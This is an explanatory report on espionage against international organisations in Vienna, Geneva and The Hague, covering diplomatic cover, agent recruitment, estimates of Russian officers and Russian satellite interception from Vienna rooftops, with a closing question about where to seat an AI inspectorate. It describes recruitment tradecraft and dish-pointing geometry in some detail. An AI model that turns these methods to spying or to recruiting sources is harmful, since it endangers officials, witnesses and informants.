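# Vienna, Geneva and The Hague as centres of espionage against international organisations, and where to base an AI inspectorate

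## What do Vienna, Geneva and The Hague host that spies want?

Vienna, Geneva and The Hague are three of Europe's main seats of international organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors work from Vienna, the United Nations has its European headquarters in Geneva, and The Hague houses the chemical-weapons inspectorate and the International Criminal Court. Foreign intelligence services post people to all three cities. Some of their spying targets Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands themselves, but much of the attraction is the organisations and the delegations that other governments send to them.

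Fondation pour Genève's *Geneva, an international role* (2026) defines an international organisation as an association of states under a treaty, with its own governing bodies and legal personality, so that it can sign agreements and bring lawsuits in its own name. Here the term also covers some bodies that rest on looser agreements than a treaty. The country where an organisation has its seat, called the host state, signs a headquarters agreement with it. This treaty fixes the organisation's immunities, the access of its staff and delegates, and the host's duty to protect it. Member governments deal with the organisation through a permanent mission, a delegation separate from the embassy to the host country. A large state can therefore keep three offices in Vienna: an embassy to Austria, a mission to the UN bodies, and a mission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe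 (OSCE).

### Vienna

Spies were working in Vienna before international organisations were based there. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France occupied Austria after 1945, and the historian Siegfried Beer, in an interview with cafébabel, traces the city's role in intelligence to those ten years, when large numbers of military and then increasingly civilian personnel were there. According to ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history, the State Treaty of 15 May 1955 provided for the four powers' withdrawal. Austria, which bordered Hungary and Czechoslovakia in the Soviet bloc, declared itself neutral later that year. Intelligence officers from both sides could live in Vienna and meet contacts in its cafés and hotels, which The World's *Inside the trial shaking Vienna's long tolerance for spies* describes as places for clandestine exchanges. They could also run operations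 across the border, as far away as Poland, according to Beer in a news report reproduced in News Sniffer's *Vienna nest of spies*. Paul Schliefsteiner, who directs an Austrian research centre on intelligence, argues in Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Spionagegesetz* that Vienna's role was partly in the interest of everybody involved. He adds that the city also appeals to intelligence officers because it is a pleasant place to live.

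According to the German Federal Foreign Office's chronology, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) set up in Vienna in 1957, and the UN opened its own office there in 1979. The IAEA checks that states use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, compare the material there with the state's own accounts, take samples and review camera footage. The agency therefore holds technical descriptions of nuclear plants in many countries, and its staff know what an inspection found before the member governments do. A state with something to hide may find the inspectors' working notes more useful than the finding, because the notes would show which site the inspectors doubt and why. If their doubts began with a tip from another government's intelligence service, a leak could also expose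 that service's source.

Less is secret at the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor the ground, sea and air for nuclear explosions. EEAS's *International Organisations in Vienna*, a guide by the European Union's diplomatic service, gives the planned size of the network as 337 facilities, of which about 90 per cent work today. The treaty is not in force because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, and on-site inspections cannot begin until they do. Even so, the organisation shares its monitoring data with its member states. A spy there might get an early look at how analysts read an ambiguous signal, which is valuable on the day of a suspected test but loses most of that value within a month.

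Spies at the OSCE, a forum of 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America, want to learn negotiating positions. The members decide by consensus, so it helps to know which delegations have instructions to hold out and which have permission to give way. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) coordinates its members' oil policies, and anyone who learns a production figure before it is announced can make money from it. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime is the secretariat for the main treaties against drug trafficking, organised crime and corruption. The drafts and negotiating papers that pass through it interest governments that would have to change their laws, including those that don't want to.

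Vienna also has a cluster of little-known export-control bodies. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a forum in which states exchange information about transfers of conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and agree on lists of what to control. A government that buys such goods through front companies would want to know which goods will be listed next and which of its purchases other states have noticed. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, which has its administrative contact point in Austria despite its name, subscribing states give each other advance notice of ballistic-missile and space launches. It had 145 subscribing states in January 2025. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that coordinate controls on nuclear exports, uses Japan's permanent mission in Vienna as its point of contact, so an intelligence service interested in the group would have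 reason to target a diplomatic mission rather than an organisation.

### Geneva

Geneva is larger and more varied. Fondation pour Genève counts 42 international organisations and 186 permanent missions to the UN there in 2026. In *Facts and figures about International Geneva*, the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) counts 45 organisations across the wider Lake Geneva region. The organisations include the UN office, the World Trade Organization, the World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the UN's offices for refugees and for human rights.

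Some of the information these organisations hold is commercial. WIPO receives international patent applications and normally keeps them confidential until 18 months after the first filing, so its systems hold details of unpublished inventions. Parties to trade disputes see draft rulings in confidence before anyone else does. Health officials may report an outbreak to the World Health Organization before their government has admitted it at home. Refugee and human-rights offices keep the names, and sometimes the whereabouts, of people who fled a government or gave evidence against it, and that government is usually the one most interested in reading the files.

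Geneva's disarmament talks also attract spies who want states' negotiating positions on weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum of 65 states that drafted the nuclear test ban in the 1990s, meets in the city's UN building. Switzerland also hosts talks between adversaries, some of them secret. The US and Soviet leaders met in Geneva in 1985 and the US and Russian presidents in 2021, and every such meeting brings in advisers who know their side's fallback positions. Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) called the city an "espionage hotspot" in *Switzerland's Security 2022*. That assessment is four years old, but the organisations that drew the spies are still there.

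### The Hague

The Netherlands hosts almost 40 intergovernmental organisations, most of them in The Hague, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands as host country for international organisations*. The figure of 520 for the region on the city's promotional site, The Hague (2026), includes embassies, consulates and private associations, so it is not comparable with the Geneva figure.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees compliance with the ban on chemical weapons and monitors their destruction, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *International legal organisations*. Its methods resemble the IAEA's. States declare their chemical plants and stocks, inspectors visit, and laboratories analyse samples. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, the suspected state has good reason to want early access to the laboratory results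 and the names of the people who supplied the samples.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) prosecutes individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and other grave offences. Its judges can issue an arrest warrant under seal so that the suspect does not learn of it and keeps travelling. Its prosecutors hold evidence that the defence has not yet seen and the names of witnesses who still live within reach of the accused. A leak of those names could get people killed, a graver harm than the spoiled inspection that could result from a leak at the IAEA.

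Europol supports the 27 EU member states against serious crime and terrorism and works with partners outside the Union, including Switzerland, according to the FDFA's *Other international institutions in The Hague* (2026). Eurojust plays a corresponding role for prosecutors. Together they hold police intelligence and plans for cross-border arrests. Even where a file leaves out an informant's name, the other details may be enough for the people he informed on to identify him. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International organisations in the Netherlands* also lists the International Court of Justice, the Permanent Court of Arbitration, the Kosovo Specialist Chambers and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. At the Claims Tribunal, two hostile governments are litigating against each other, and each would gain from reading the other's drafts.

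### Why one posting reaches so far

Because so many of these bodies share a city, an intelligence service does not have to pursue each one separately. Austria had 8,199 accredited staff of embassies, missions and organisations on 1 March 2025, not counting 3,776 family members, according to the Austrian Court of Audit (Rechnungshof Österreich, *IKS-Elemente der Spionageprävention im Innenministerium, Verteidigungsministerium und Außenministerium*, 2026). Of these, 1,784 worked for embassies and consulates, 692 for missions and observer missions to international organisations, and 5,723, about seven in ten, for the organisations themselves. Almost all of these people are there legitimately, but they also give an intelligence officer looking for sources a large pool of possible contacts, many of them within a few underground stops of one another.

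A post in a permanent mission gives someone good reasons to talk to diplomats and officials at these organisations. A delegate to the UN bodies in Vienna can enter the building that houses the IAEA, the CTBTO and the UN drugs office, sit in committee with diplomats from countries that would never let him in, and invite one of them to lunch. Nobody would think the invitation odd, because diplomats routinely meet over lunch.

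Visitors are also of interest to spies. Geneva hosts more than 6,000 conferences a year, according to the FDFA, with about 581,000 delegates, some of whom attend only by video link. It also receives over 4,000 visits a year by heads of state, ministers and other dignitaries. Officials who work in guarded buildings at home spend a week in a hotel, using a laptop and a phone on a network they don't control.

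Austria's domestic security service, the DSN, attributes foreign interest in the country to its history, geography, EU membership, technical know-how and role as host to international organisations. Its *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2025* (2026) links the unusual density of foreign diplomats to that hosting role. European governments expelled many Russian diplomats after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the report says Russia's diplomatic staff in Austria stayed numerous, mainly because of its missions to the organisations in Vienna. According to the DSN, Russian services use Austria to plan operations elsewhere in Europe. An international organisation can therefore attract intelligence officers who have little interest in the organisation itself.

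Other cities also host what spies want. Polemics, drawing on the historian Thomas Riegler, ranks Brussels above Vienna as a city of spies because Brussels has both NATO and the EU institutions.

### Officers, agents and the services that watch them

An intelligence officer is an employee of an intelligence service. An agent is someone, such as a translator in a secretariat, whom an officer recruits to supply information or carry out tasks. Newspapers often confuse the two terms.

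An intelligence officer under diplomatic cover holds a post as an accredited diplomat or mission employee. Accreditation means that the sending state has notified the host state of the person's appointment and the host has accepted it. The post gives the holder immunity from arrest or trial in the host state unless the sending state waives it. The premises of missions and international organisations are inviolable, which means the host's police may not enter them without consent. The host state can declare a diplomat persona non grata, or unwelcome, and the diplomat must then leave.

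Intelligence services can collect some information without recruiting anyone inside the target. They can intercept communications (signals intelligence) or try to break into a network from nearby, such as from a car beside the building (a close-access operation). For small jobs, they increasingly pay disposable agents, whom they often find online and hire for a single task such as photographing an entrance. Many of these agents do not know whom they are working for.

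Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, watching and stopping foreign intelligence services. The DSN does most civilian counterintelligence in Austria, as the FIS does in Switzerland. In the Netherlands, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD share the work. Host governments have a reputation to protect. When Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, presented a bill against espionage, one reason she gave was the country's standing as a seat of some fifty organisations, ABC Color reported. Parliament has yet to pass the bill.

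That standing may soon matter to an AI inspectorate, a proposed international body that would check whether states and AI developers keep to an agreement on AI. If governments create one, it will need a seat, and these three cities are obvious candidates. Most governments already have diplomats there, the host countries have long experience with headquarters agreements, and Vienna and The Hague have people who know how to run inspections. But the inspectorate would also be close to the foreign intelligence officers already posted there, and its founders would have to decide how much that should count against choosing one of these cities.

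## How do intelligence officers work under diplomatic cover, and how many are there?

To place an intelligence officer under diplomatic cover, the sending state gives the host the usual notice that a new second secretary will join its embassy or permanent mission. The notice includes his name and rank but not his real employer. A large embassy has many posts at this level, so one more political or economic officer attracts little attention. He usually does some of the work that goes with the title, because a diplomat who never drafts a report or covers a meeting soon makes people curious.

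### From accreditation to the first report

Host governments can check newcomers before accepting them. In Switzerland this is partly the job of the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS). According to its *Situation Report 2022* (2022), the FIS screened 4,395 profiles in 2021 and recommended refusing one accreditation. The total combines diplomats and international officials awaiting accreditation with foreigners applying for visas or work permits. The next edition, *Lagebericht 2023* (2023), gives 6,095 profiles for 2022 and six accreditations that the service recommended refusing. Screening works when a name is already on file, for instance because another country has expelled the person. It does little against a young officer on a first posting abroad, who has a genuine diplomatic passport and no record.

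Accredited officers have immunity, so they run much less risk than their agents. If the police catch an officer taking documents from an agent, the officer flies home and the agent stands trial, unless the agent also has immunity. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that governs embassies, also protects an embassy's administrative and technical staff from criminal prosecution. An intelligence service can therefore place an officer as an archivist or a communications technician, and a count of diplomats alone would miss officers in those posts.

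The Federal Intelligence Service judges that many of the officers in Geneva are probably source handlers. Their main task is to recruit people who have access to important information or can lead them to someone who does. The recruitment cycle, as practitioners call it, begins with spotting, which means going to many events and noticing who works where. The officer then tries to find out what each promising person has access to and what she might want. A translator in a secretariat, for example, sees drafts before the delegates do, and she may have a contract that ends soon, a sick parent, or a strong feeling that her government is in the wrong.

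The slowest part is cultivation. Over some months the officer invites the translator to lunch, does her small favours and asks questions that anybody could answer. He may offer a fee for a short written analysis based on public documents. She gets used to answering him and to accepting something in return. He asks for a confidential paper only when he expects her to agree, and she may not suspect anything until then. Geneva suits this stage because most targets live and work in or near the city, so the two can meet often without it looking unusual. For sensitive steps, such as handing over documents, they can cross into France, where Swiss counterintelligence has more trouble following them.

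Running an agent takes a lot of time. Before a meeting, the officer has to make sure that nobody is watching him, and afterwards he has to write it up. The Federal Intelligence Service estimates that a professional can covertly handle three to five sources. At that rate, ten full-time handlers could run at most 30 to 50 agents, but the actual number at any station is not public.

The mission sends the officer's reports home by encrypted link or in the diplomatic bag. The host may not interfere with either channel, and it may not open the bag or hold it back. Austrian intelligence officials told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that Russia also sends large amounts of cash by road into countries such as Lithuania, and that Russian diplomats posted in Austria then carry it around Europe, often in diplomatic pouches.

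Russian services recruit agents online, but the Federal Intelligence Service's *La sécurité de la Suisse* (2026) predicts that online recruitment will not replace officers on the spot, even in the long run. An agent who meets his handler in person has a closer and more reliable relationship with him than one who never does. This is a large part of why diplomatic posts remain so valuable to the Russians.

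### What a permanent mission adds

An intelligence officer at an embassy in Bern has good reasons to know Swiss officials, but he has to contrive a meeting if he wants to know an Indonesian trade negotiator. At a mission in Geneva, he may sit two seats away from her. His badge gets him into the meeting and into the corridor and coffee bar, where delegates settle much of the wording between sessions. He sees the same people for three or four years, so he can notice who is short of money or visibly dislikes the instructions from home.

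According to the Federal Intelligence Service, Russian officers with diplomatic cover attend assemblies and discussions at the UN in Geneva partly to identify people they might recruit. They try to get information from the staff of international organisations and from other countries' missions. A significant share of Russian intelligence activity in Switzerland has foreign rather than Swiss targets. Receptions at the Russian missions also help, because officers can make a first approach there on protected premises.

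In Ukrinform's *Russia poses biggest espionage threat in Switzerland*, Boris Bondarev, a former Russian diplomat, calls Geneva one of the most important hubs for the Russian secret services and says Moscow sends many spies to Switzerland. He had no reason to protect his government after breaking with it, but a former insider's voluntary account is still better evidence than a Swiss official's inference alone.

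A mission also gives an intelligence service a part in negotiations, which an embassy mostly cannot. An officer whose cover job is to negotiate does negotiate, and the head of his service can influence the talks through him. The Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) adds that a service and its foreign ministry do not always want the same thing. A delegate arguing over the wording of an inspection rule may therefore be working for the people who would have something to hide from the inspectors. Senior intelligence officials also come to Geneva for talks between adversaries, and the FIS expected more such visits as great-power rivalry grew.

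Some officers work inside the organisations. The FIS listed international organisations among the employers of foreign intelligence officers in Geneva, along with companies and the media. An official of an organisation can have better access to its files than any delegate, though his immunity usually covers only what he does as part of his job. He is on the organisation's staff list rather than his country's diplomatic list, so estimates based on the number of people at an embassy or mission don't include him.

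### Counting Russian officers in Switzerland

No public list of intelligence officers exists, so every figure is an estimate. Usually a security service starts with the number of accredited staff and works out what share it knows or suspects to be intelligence officers. It may have seen an officer meet a source, or a partner service may have identified him at an earlier posting. The Federal Intelligence Service acknowledges that, because spying is secret, neither the spies nor their victims nor counterintelligence officers know its full extent in any one place.

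The best-known Swiss figure dates from 2023, when about 220 people were accredited as diplomatic or technical-administrative staff at Russia's diplomatic and consular missions in Geneva and Bern. The Federal Intelligence Service considered it very likely that at least a third of them, or about 73 people, worked for the Russian services. The count excludes spouses and children. Many English readers know a slightly weaker version of the estimate, because the Associated Press report carried by The Independent used "likely" instead of "very likely".

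Two other numbers fit it quite well. The Swiss foreign ministry later counted 218 accredited Russians, according to Swissinfo's *Russia poses the biggest espionage threat in Switzerland*. The article calls them diplomats, but the closeness of the two totals suggests that it means the same mixed group. A senior FIS official told a parliamentary committee that about 80 Russian agents were active in the country, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ukrinform's *Switzerland hosts largest number of Russian spies across Europe*. By "agents" the article evidently means officers. The 73 and the 80 both come from the FIS, so they do not confirm each other independently.

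An older estimate looks lower. According to Swissinfo's *One in four Russian diplomats in Switzerland is a spy, report claims*, the Swiss government had written publicly of well-founded suspicions that more than a quarter of an unnamed country's diplomatic staff were spies. In 2018, two Swiss newspapers saw a confidential assessment and identified the country as Russia. They counted 83 Russian diplomats at the embassy in Bern and at consulates, plus 67 officials in Bern without accreditation. Russia's embassy called the allegations "simply absurd".

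The estimates of a quarter in 2018 and a third in 2023 do not show whether the number of officers changed, because the first covers only diplomatic staff and the second covers diplomatic and technical staff together. It is also unclear whether the journalists' head count of 83 includes the permanent mission in Geneva, where the newspapers thought much of the spying took place. A quarter of 83 is about 21, but the same articles mention dozens of officers, so the FIS probably used a different head count.

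In 2026 the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) wrote that a "handful" of states each have dozens of presumed intelligence officers in Switzerland, most of them under diplomatic, consular or administrative-technical cover, and that Russia has the largest presence. Swissinfo's *Swiss security situation is worsening, says intelligence chief* applies the word "dozens" to Russia specifically. This wording is vaguer than the 2023 estimate and neither confirms nor replaces it, since "dozens" could mean 40 or 90. The FIS added that most of the Russian intelligence staff work for the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, and that the GRU, the military service, also runs networks of agents in the country.

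Even a perfect count would miss officers who live abroad and come to Switzerland for a few days to meet a source. *Switzerland's Security 2025* (2025), by the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), mentions such visitors posing as tourists, business people or journalists. The estimate could also be too high, if the FIS has counted as an officer a diplomat who merely passes gossip to one. A security service that wants more money or wider powers has some interest in a high figure, although the FIS has used cautious wording for several years.

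### Counting them in Vienna and The Hague

The published figures for Vienna vary more, mostly because they count different things. Belsat's *We explain why Vienna has been a paradise for Russian spies* (2023) put the number still there in August 2023 at 180. This seems to count only diplomats, since it follows a sentence about expelled Russian diplomats, but the article gives no source and doesn't make clear whether the figure includes the missions to international organisations.

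A 2024 Wall Street Journal article in To Vima put the number of Russian state employees in Austria at more than 500. Intelligence officials told the newspaper that the total had been between 300 and 400 two years earlier. More than half of the 500 were diplomats and administrators, and the article does not state what the others did. The total does not seem to include families, since the article refers to employees.

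These figures may be compatible because they count different groups. If Vienna had about 180 Russian diplomats, Austria as a whole could plausibly have had somewhat more than 250 diplomats and administrators, and guards, drivers and other employees could bring the total above 500. The difference between 180 in 2023 and 500 in 2024 therefore doesn't show that the Russian presence almost tripled. The rise from between 300 and 400 to more than 500 does compare the same kind of count, but it relies on unnamed officials whose service was asking the government for more expulsions at the time.

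It is harder still to say how many of these people are spies. The Austrian officials say up to half of "them" are, but it is unclear whether "them" means all 500 state employees, which would give a maximum of 250, or only the diplomats and administrators, which would give about 125. Sergey Zhirnov, a former KGB officer, told Belsat he thinks at least a third of the 180 Russian diplomats in Vienna are spies, which would be 60 or more. The public estimates therefore run from about 60 to about 250. If these sources are broadly right, several dozen is a safe minimum and a figure above 100 is quite possible.

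Austria may have more Russian spies than Switzerland, which is often said to have the most in Europe. Ukrinform says the 80 officers in Switzerland are a fifth of those in Europe, which would put the European total at about 400. The lower reading of Austrian officials' upper limit would give Austria well over a quarter of that total, and the higher reading more than half. The FIS claimed only that Switzerland was among the European countries with the most Russian officers under diplomatic cover.

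In March 2022, the Dutch government announced that it was expelling 17 Russians accredited as diplomats whom it had identified as intelligence officers. Unlike the Swiss figure of a third and the Austrian figure of half, this number counts only people whom the Dutch services were confident enough to name to the Russian ambassador. It is therefore a minimum for that month, because it excludes any officers they had missed. It also doesn't describe the Russian presence in The Hague today, because those 17 had to leave.

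### Did the expelled officers move to Vienna and Geneva?

Within eighteen months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, EU countries had expelled more than 400 Russian diplomats and Austria had expelled four, according to Belsat. The Wall Street Journal put the number expelled from European capitals at 600 and described them all as spies posing as diplomats. Switzerland announced no expulsions, but the Swiss newspaper Blick reported that some had taken place discreetly, according to The Record. Many commentators have concluded that the Russian intelligence services moved their people to the countries that were slow to act.

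In 2022 the Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) expected that if the expelling states kept replacements out, Russian services would send officers to other states, which might include Switzerland. A year later, its figures showed that the numbers of Russian intelligence officers and accredited Russians in Switzerland had both stayed stable. If Blick was right about the discreet expulsions, Russia may have filled the empty posts, but it did not visibly add to them.

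The claim has more support in Austria. Dozens of the expelled spies have reappeared there, according to intelligence officials quoted in To Vima, and the number of Russian state employees rose by at least 100 in two years. The officials also said that when Germany closed the Russian consulate in Munich in 2023, the staff moved to Salzburg, just across the border. But nearly all of this evidence comes from unnamed officials, and the newspaper published no names or accreditation dates that an outsider could check.

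It is also hard to reconcile with another Swiss judgement. The Federal Intelligence Service thought it extremely likely that Russia would be unable to use the expelled officers anywhere on the European continent for some years, because their names were known and Russians with diplomatic passports now needed a visa to enter the Schengen area, Europe's zone without internal border checks. Both accounts could be partly true. Austria may have accepted people whom other governments had expelled, or the Austrian officials may have counted some who came as visitors or under other cover. It is impossible to tell without names, and the Swiss statement was a forecast about individuals, made before the Austrian officials spoke.

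When Poland or the Czech Republic expels most of its Russian intelligence officers, Moscow can give their work to officers already in Vienna, who then make up a larger share of the total. Western security officials suspect Russian operatives in Vienna of helping to recruit and pay people who tracked arms shipments in Poland. They also say that the cash paid to the criminals who shot a defected Russian helicopter pilot in Spain came from Vienna. Because diplomats could travel freely within the Schengen area, the Czech government proposed restricting Russian diplomats to the country where they were posted.

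The expulsions still hurt the services. The Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) reported that the remaining officers met more distrust and that some existing sources probably withdrew because of the war. The lost officers' knowledge of countries and languages was hard to replace. Russia could try to send officers among Ukrainian refugees, but refugees aren't invited to diplomatic receptions, and the FIS did not consider this an adequate substitute for at least the first few years.

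According to the Federal Intelligence Service, by 2026 the Russian services were rebuilding their structures in Europe, and in some places enlarging them, wherever nobody hindered them. This is the best recent evidence for displacement in general, although the service names no cities and gives no numbers. The evidence supports the claim that countries with few expulsions kept a large Russian presence while their neighbours lost theirs. It also points to growth in Austria, but not in Switzerland.

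### Officers from other countries

China is the other main espionage threat in Switzerland, but it relies less on diplomatic cover than Russia does. The Federal Intelligence Service estimated in 2023 that China had dozens of officers posing as embassy or consular staff, markedly fewer than Russia, even though China employed more people at its missions. Chinese officers more often pose as scientists, journalists or business people. They have no immunity in these roles, and a scientist cannot attend a closed session of a UN committee. But the host's foreign ministry never sees their names on an accreditation request, and expelling diplomats would not remove them.

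The Federal Intelligence Service added in 2026 that China also uses travelling officers whose cover stories change from trip to trip. Chinese citizens and organisations are legally required to cooperate with their country's authorities, including its intelligence services. A service can therefore ask for help from people who have never been on its payroll, and no count of officers would include them. This legal duty does not make every Chinese researcher in Geneva a spy.

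The Local's *'A spy paradise'*, which relies on the newspaper Die Presse, names Russia, China, Iran and Turkey as the main states that spy in Austria, and describes embassies as important sites for spying. It attributes the underlying report to the BVT, although the DSN had already replaced the BVT by then. It gives no officer numbers for any of the four states.

The Federal Intelligence Service said in 2025 that a number of states mainly monitor their own communities abroad, while Russia and China have enough people and money to work against other targets as well, including international organisations. Iranian services in Europe, it says, mostly watch Iranians who have fled and the missions of countries that Tehran regards as enemies, such as Israel. Fewer countries therefore systematically target the organisations than have intelligence officers in Geneva, though a smaller service could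 still put its whole effort into the one body that is investigating its government.

Western states spy from these cities too. The CIA has its regional centre for eastern Europe and the Balkans in Vienna, according to To Vima. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor who leaked documents about US surveillance in 2013, told the Guardian that year that the CIA had posted him to Geneva under diplomatic cover in 2007 to look after the security of its computers. In his account, CIA officers who wanted a Swiss banker's secrets got him drunk and encouraged him to drive home. When the police arrested him, the officer who had befriended him offered to help, and the banker became an agent.

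The story comes from Snowden himself and describes a much rougher method than months of lunches. His job also shows that an intelligence officer at a mission may never recruit anybody. Some of the 73 or more Russians in the Swiss estimate presumably maintain equipment or encrypt messages, so the number of recruiters must be smaller. The Swiss reports give no figure for Americans working in the same way in Geneva or Vienna. The FIS exchanges information with more than a hundred partner services and has little to gain from publishing estimates of their staff.

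## What do the antennas on mission rooftops collect?

Some of the equipment that intelligence staff run at a Russian mission is on the roof. Embassies commonly have a satellite dish to communicate with their own capital. A similar dish can also receive signals that a satellite is sending to someone else.

### How a dish receives other people's signals

A communications satellite receives a signal from a ground station and sends it back down on another frequency over a wide area, called its footprint, which can cover most of a continent. If an aid worker in Chad sends a file to an office in Vienna this way, the signal may also reach rooftops across central Europe. Anyone there can record it with a large enough dish, a receiver for the right frequency band and software that sorts the data.

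A listener in Vienna receives only what satellites send down to that part of Europe. The office's reply to Chad may come down in a separate beam over Africa, in which case the listener gets only one side of the exchange. Beam coverage is also a reason to put a dish abroad, because a mission in Vienna is inside some of the narrower beams that serve western and central Europe but don't reach Moscow.

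Host authorities cannot easily find out what a dish is receiving, because it gives off almost no signal. The police can photograph it from outside, but the premises are inviolable, so they may not go up to the roof to inspect the receiver.

### Working back from the angle to the satellite

Photographs are useful because many communications satellites appear stationary from the ground. These geostationary satellites circle about 35,800 km above the equator in the time the earth takes to turn once. A large dish receives from a very narrow part of the sky, often less than a degree wide, so it has to point almost exactly at its satellite.

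Take a dish in Vienna, at 48.2° north and 16.4° east, and a satellite above the equator at the same longitude. The dish must face due south, and only its elevation, the angle above the horizon, is unknown. The satellite is r = 42,164 km from the centre of the earth, and Vienna is about R = 6,378 km from it. If φ is Vienna's latitude, the satellite is r cos φ − R, or 21,726 km, above the flat plane of the city's horizon, and r sin φ, or 31,432 km, to the south along that plane. The elevation e follows from the ratio of the two distances:

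tan e = (r cos φ − R) / (r sin φ) = 21,726 / 31,432 ≈ 0.691, so e ≈ 34.7°

An observer can work out which satellite a dish points at from photographs. An aerial photograph gives the dish's compass direction, and a photograph from the side gives its tilt. If the dish points 8.6° west of due south, the difference in longitude between Vienna and the satellite, d, follows from tan d = sin φ × tan 8.6°, where φ is Vienna's latitude. This gives about 6.4°, which puts the satellite near 10° east. Operators publish their satellites' positions, so the observer can look up which one is there.

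A dish's compass direction is a better guide than its tilt to which satellite it receives from. For the satellite at 10° east, the elevation is 34.3°, less than half a degree below the first result, and few photographs would show the difference. The tilt can also mislead, because many dishes have the receiver off to one side and appear to point lower in the sky than they do. Some satellites are so close together that an observer cannot tell them apart by the dish's angle, and has to identify the receiver and work out which frequencies it covers.

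### What encryption leaves

An antenna can record a signal that the listener cannot read. If the aid worker's computer encrypts the file before sending it, the recording is useless without the key. Even a large intelligence service cannot break modern, properly set up encryption by trying keys. Armed forces routinely encrypt sensitive traffic, so a dish aimed at a military satellite does not mean that anybody is reading military messages.

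Some traffic still goes out unencrypted, because the equipment is old, encryption costs money or uses capacity, or each company in the chain assumes that another has dealt with it. Even encrypted traffic can show which terminals are active, when, and how much they send. If an inspection team's terminal is normally quiet and transmits for six hours one night, someone watching could guess that the team has found something. An intelligence service can also store encrypted recordings in case it later steals the key or gets a computer that can break the cipher.

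### The roofs in Vienna

The Financial Times published an investigation of Russian sites in Vienna in March 2026. According to *Russia Quietly Expands Intelligence Hub in Vienna* (The Moscow Times, 2026), Western officials told the Financial Times that the city had become one of Russia's largest covert signals intelligence platforms in the West. Many dishes had appeared on Russian-owned buildings over two years. *Russia establishes Vienna as key western spy hub targeting NATO* (Paganini, 2026) lists the embassy, a cultural centre, a former sanatorium and apartments among the sites.

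The main site is the compound of Russia's mission to the UN bodies, in Vienna's Donaustadt district, across the Danube from the old city. Locals call it "Russencity". Russia began building it in the 1980s, and it covers about 37,000 square metres, according to DSN's *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2024* (2025). (The Insider gives nine hectares, probably a mistake for nine acres.) Diplomats live there, but the DSN describes it as mainly a workplace, including for staff who use the rooftop dishes to intercept signals.

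Much of the detailed public evidence comes from NomenNescio, a group of Vienna engineers and radio enthusiasts who spent two years photographing the compound. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet, the group's spokesman, the journalist Erich Moechel, told the Financial Times that most of the dishes point west, towards some of the 18 geostationary satellites between the prime meridian and 15° east. "West" is a little misleading, because by the formula above all 18 lie between about 2° and 22° west of due south. They are on average little more than a degree apart, so the group had to measure carefully.

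According to Hvylya, the group named four satellites as targets: Eutelsat 3B, Eutelsat 10B, SES-5 and Rascom QAF1. All four carry communications between Africa and Europe. Eutelsat 10B is at 10° east, as in the example. Eutelsat 3B and Rascom QAF1 are both close to 3° east, so a dish's angle alone can't show which of them it is facing. The group also looked at the hardware. Moechel's *Russia’s Satellite Spy Station in Vienna with Technology from NATO Suppliers* traces all the components of four large dishes to two companies that supply Western armed forces, Norsat of Canada and Swedish Microwave. The components are therefore professional equipment, but an embassy might buy the same parts for its own communications.

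Moechel also has doubts about the embassy itself, in the third district. He told Euronews (2026) that one antenna there "points far to the west", towards commercial satellites between Europe and Africa, and that this was not usual embassy communication. The direction alone would not prove that, because a dish used to communicate with Moscow points at a satellite, which could be west of Vienna. The argument depends on which satellites these are. Russia might rent capacity on one of them to reach its embassies in Africa, but that would hardly explain why there are so many dishes or why they keep turning.

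The best-known movement of a rooftop dish came in February 2026, around the time of the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. Charter97's *The Largest "lair" Of Russian Electronic Intelligence Is Uncovered In Vienna* (2026) reports that a large dish changed direction on the eve of the conference and returned to its old position the day after it. The obvious inference is that Russian officers wanted to intercept signals from a satellite that the delegations were using.

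This single coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. In Dnevnik.hr's *Uzbuna u Beču*, Moechel calls one movement a week "the absolute minimum". If he is right, some dish will turn around the time of almost any important meeting, and it would take a log of several months to show whether the movements cluster around conferences. The frequent turning is more informative, because a dish used only as a link to Moscow rarely needs to move. It also suggests that operators are choosing between satellites, and they may be doing so more often than the photographs show. Kyiv Post mentions movable lenses on the receivers, which might let a dish switch to a neighbouring satellite while the reflector stays still. Moechel cautions that his group has analysed only a small part of the activity.

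Austria's security service, the DSN, had reached a similar conclusion earlier. The coverage in March 2026 quoted its warning that the stations' technical capabilities and adjustable direction were a serious risk, but that warning comes from its annual report on 2023 (DSN, 2024). There the DSN described Vienna as a Russian hub for signals intelligence against NATO states. It wrote that Russia could aim the dishes at the military satellites of European NATO members and at international and national organisations, and that new installations had gone up on the "Russencity" roof since early 2022.

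The DSN is also concerned about signals that aren't sent by satellite. Shortwave antennas at the site can cover frequencies on which Austrian security authorities communicate, and some of the country's constitutional institutions are within range. *Russian diplomatic facilities serve as SIGINT nests in Europe* (Gielewska and Panyi, 2023) reported that Russian embassies in other cities also intercept mobile-phone data and calls. Distance to the target matters much more for this kind of work than for satellite interception, and the Donaustadt compound is in the same district as the UN's Vienna headquarters.

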